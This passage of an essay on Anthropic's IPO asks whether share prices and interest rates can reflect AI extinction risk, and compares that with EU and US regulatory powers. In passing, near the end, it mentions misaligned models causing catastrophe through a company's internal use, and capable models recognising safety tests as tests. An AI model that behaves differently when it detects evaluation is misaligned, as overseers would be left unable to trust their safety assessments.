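Companies in other dangerous industries need a regulator's approval even after investors have funded them. Oklo, an American company developing small nuclear reactors, listed its shares in New York in 2024. Two years earlier, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had rejected its licence application because it hadn't supplied enough information about safety. Investors could bet that Oklo would eventually get a licence, and some did very well, but Oklo still couldn't start a commercial reactor without one. Biotechnology companies likewise go public years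 before the Food and Drug Administration allows them to sell a drug.

In both industries the SEC can ignore safety because another agency is responsible for it. When a drug company warns in its prospectus that a medicine may prove dangerous, readers know that a regulator that can refuse approval will review the evidence. Nobody in the United States has equivalent power over the training of an AI model. The question in Lianhe Zaobao arises from this gap, which the SEC could not fill by reviewing prospectuses more strictly.

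### What a share price can reflect

Investors might still restrain Anthropic without meaning to. If they thought it was likely to cause a disaster, its share price would be low, it would find money harder to raise, and its managers would have a reason to be careful. Li Ke'ai (2026) relies on a similar idea in a Lianhe Zaobao column published the day after the filing, *Anthropic启动IPO 这场AI盛宴有多大？* (roughly, "Anthropic launches its IPO: how big is this AI feast?"). Li argues that because the company openly lists catastrophic AI accidents among its risks, the market must consider how much liability the company might create as well as how much revenue.

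This is right about accidents that leave someone alive to sue, but not about extinction. Suppose an Anthropic share and a government bond are each expected to be worth $100 in ten years, ignoring interest and the risk of extinction. If an investor accepts Hubinger's estimate and puts the chance of extinction within the decade at 10%, the expected value of each falls to $90, because both would be worthless after extinction. The investor therefore gains nothing by selling one to buy the other.

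| Event with a 10% chance | Expected value of the share | Expected value of the bond | Does it favour the bond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | $90 | $90 | No |
| An accident that bankrupts Anthropic | $90 | $100 | Yes |
| An accident that hurts other people, for which Anthropic never pays | $100 | $100 | No |

The example is a little too simple, because extinction is more likely in some futures than in others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI stays roughly as useful as it is now and the share is worth $100, and a 50% chance that AI becomes enormously powerful and the share is worth $300. Without extinction, the share's expected value would be $200. If the whole 10% risk of extinction falls in the second future, the chance that the share is worth $300 drops from 50% to 40%, and its expected value drops to $170. That is a loss of 15%, compared with 10% for the bond. A careful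 investor might therefore value Anthropic slightly lower because of extinction risk, but would still pay far more for the share because AI might become enormously powerful, which is the future where that risk arises.

Worry about extinction should show up more clearly in interest rates. A 10% risk over ten years is roughly 1% a year, so a lender who believed in that risk would want about one percentage point more interest on every long loan to make up for the chance of never being repaid. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023) that this would happen if markets took the danger seriously. Rates would also rise, they argued, if markets expected AI to make everyone much richer, since people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. High rates would therefore be consistent with markets expecting either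 the catastrophe in Anthropic's risk factors or the "age of miracles" the company promises elsewhere.

Nor can anyone place an ordinary bet on extinction, because the winner could not collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky found a way round this in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here on 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky, who expects disaster, got the money first. In effect the bet is a loan, which is another reason to look for such fears in interest rates before looking in the price of a single share. (It also makes 王's complaint, that Wall Street packaged "the possibility of destruction" as a financial product, wrong in a literal sense. No share pays out on destruction.)

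Smaller risks do lower the share price. Lepore notes Anthropic's warning that even public worry about catastrophe could harm its reputation and brand. 凤凰网 highlights another warning, that customers might sue Anthropic when something goes wrong, even if those customers were responsible for setting up and supervising the system. Investors can estimate such losses, at least roughly. If they see a 5% chance of an accident whose lawsuits and new rules would halve Anthropic's value, they should pay 2.5% less for the shares. At the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.4 trillion, that comes to about $35 billion, enough to justify spending a lot to prevent such an accident.

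The mechanism starts to fail when the harm exceeds what the company could pay, because shareholders cannot lose more than they put in. For example, a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage amounts to $50 billion of expected damage. Even if courts made Anthropic pay everything it had, its shareholders' expected loss would be only $14 billion, and victims, insurers and taxpayers would bear the other $36 billion.

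In practice the shareholders' part would be even smaller, because many victims could never prove which model had hurt them or would live where they couldn't sue. Harm to people who own no shares affects the price only as far as someone can make Anthropic pay for it. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would harm everyone and leave no one to claim compensation. The share price also leaves out benefits to outsiders. If Claude helped to find a cure for cancer, the price would reflect Anthropic's fees but not the years of life that patients gained.

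Semafor had joked about part of this in its mock prospectus, encouraging investors to value the company by its "terminal value" and then reconsidering the word "terminal". Terminal value is the worth analysts assign to all the years beyond their forecast. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, most of the value lies in those later years, which is also when a sufficiently advanced system is most likely to exist.

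### What the buyers decided

Anthropic and its selling shareholders easily sold 980 million shares, raising $81.3 billion. According to Direct Message News, trading opened at $111.50, well above the offer price. At the first day's close of $97.17, investors who bought in the offering were up 17%, but those who bought at the opening price were down 13%.

Anthropic's debut was normal for an IPO. Ro (2026), in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*, cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that the average IPO rises about 19% on its first day and then trails the market by about 21% over three years. 新京报's *拿下史上最大IPO，谁有权定义AI安全边界？* (2026), a comment piece in a Beijing newspaper (roughly, "After the biggest IPO in history, who has the right to define the boundaries of AI safety?"), notes that the valuation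 fell short of the $2 trillion people had earlier talked of. It attributes this to weaker enthusiasm for AI spending and growing doubts about the company's story.

The price later rose by more than half in under two weeks, from the $70s to its high on 3 December. Changes in investors' views of extinction can't explain a rise that large. In the simple example above, if every investor's estimate of the risk fell overnight from Hubinger's 10% to zero, the share's expected value would rise by only 11%, from $90 to $100, and so would the bond's.

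A successful sale is therefore no evidence that investors rejected the warning. Someone who thought extinction impossible and someone who put its probability at 10% could both have paid $83 if they expected the same profits from Anthropic in the futures where people survive. A failed sale would have been equally uninformative, since buyers might have been put off by the spending on computing power. The listing measured little beyond the market's appetite for AI, which *Anthropic's IPO* (Kang, 2026) had said beforehand it would test.

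Ro argues that investors should ignore the danger of extinction. He accepts that it is a major concern for society but would not sell shares over it. If there is no catastrophe, an investor who stayed in the market has lost nothing by worrying, and if there is one, "money won't be your biggest problem". He also calls the risk a low-probability one, though his reasoning works about as well at 10% as at one in a million.

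Setting the risk aside is sound advice for someone managing savings, which is also why share buyers are poor judges of it on everyone else's behalf. If they all set it aside, Anthropic pays no more for capital than a company that endangers nobody.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the big AI companies, gave the opposite advice in a piece titled "Just say no to Anthropic's IPO". People can have good reasons to refuse, such as thinking the shares too expensive or not wanting to profit from something they consider reckless. But refusing to buy does not reduce a person's own exposure to the risk of extinction, and it would restrain Anthropic only if enough people joined in. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that when ethical investors sell a company's shares, less scrupulous ones buy them at so small a discount that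 the company has little reason to change. Anthropic's shares had plenty of other buyers in November.

Many of the people who end up owning Anthropic shares will not have chosen to. Li Yaning (2026), in Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic筹千亿美元上市 新加坡投资者如何参与？* (roughly, "Anthropic's $100 billion listing: how can Singapore investors take part?"), explains that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 index could soon hold the shares if the company qualifies for fast entry. These funds buy the stocks in the index regardless of what a prospectus contains. CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026), a commentary by an academic, argues more broadly that most investors can now hardly avoid holding AI risk.

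Others had no chance to decide. Li Yaning cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was considering setting aside 15% to 20% of the offering for small investors, and that the plan included only Japan and Australia in the Asia-Pacific region. Most of Lianhe Zaobao's readers in Singapore could not have bought at the offer price, let alone had a say in the risk. Direct Message News points out that investors can buy a share of the upside, but nobody can pay to avoid the downside.

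### Who else could judge

The European Commission already has some of the powers that the SEC lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of these risks includes harm to public safety and to "society as a whole", so it covers harm to people who neither own shares nor use Claude.

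Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, by 王's figures, so a fine this year could be at most about $140 million. A fine in 2027 could reach about $1.5 billion if the company's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third-quarter revenue. That is far more than California can fine a company for a violation of SB 53.

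The Commission still depends on the companies for the first assessment. In the code of practice that Anthropic signed in 2025, developers agree to define in advance which risks they would accept and then to judge their models against that standard. Officials can challenge the result, but they start from the company's own work. A larger difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models that reach the European market and largely exempts research and testing before then. Anthropic thinks a catastrophe caused by misaligned models is more likely to come from its own internal use of them. The Commission could keep such a model from European customers without being able to stop Anthropic from using it in San Francisco to build the next one.

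In June, the US government also restricted Anthropic's models directly, through export controls. As Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the day after Amodei published a long essay on AI policy. Officials can therefore act without waiting for shareholders when they think a model is dangerous. But export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, so they are of little use against a danger that could begin inside the company's own offices. A company also needs a published standard to know what would satisfy the government.

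Amodei's November proposals come closer to what a judge of extinction risk would need. He wants a law that requires outside testing of the strongest models and lets the government block training it considers too risky. He also wants the waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. Unlike the European rules, these measures would apply before a model was ready to sell. They would also apply to Anthropic's American rivals, which would remove the company's main excuse for not stopping alone.

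Requiring government approval would raise serious difficulties. The government would have to decide what counts as too risky before the model exists, using tests that a capable model may recognise as tests. Most of the people qualified to make that decision work for the companies, and many own shares in them. Sacks would add that Anthropic would be helping to write rules for its competitors. An American law would also not bind developers in China. Shareholders are still no better a choice, since they face the same uncertainty with less information and no power to block anything. But an agency would need its own experts, protected from industry influence, before its approval was worth much.

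For now, Anthropic makes most of these decisions itself. At the opening bell on Nasdaq, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that" AI systems "are safe", but didn't say whose confidence would count. 新京报 objects that Anthropic is acting as both player and referee. It also reports that nearly a hundred AI researchers, founders and scientists marked the listing with an open letter, "The MisAnthropic Statement". The signatories argued that the company should not use the protection of humanity as a reason to gain more control over AI's future. That objection would be weaker if the government could overrule Anthropic, though critics could still complain that the company had too much influence over the law.

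Elected legislators are the obvious people to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they disagree widely. Senator Bernie Sanders said after Coxon's resignation that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Warren wants Congress to act quickly on safeguards for advanced AI, and she wants the SEC to protect investors in the meantime. Amodei wants limits on training without a general pause.

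Legislators can choose among these options without settling whether Hubinger's 10% is right. If the true figure were one in a thousand, an investor could ignore it. For a government, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people equals eight million deaths on average. No regulator would let a company run that risk with a reactor or a drug just because it had accurately described the danger to its shareholders.
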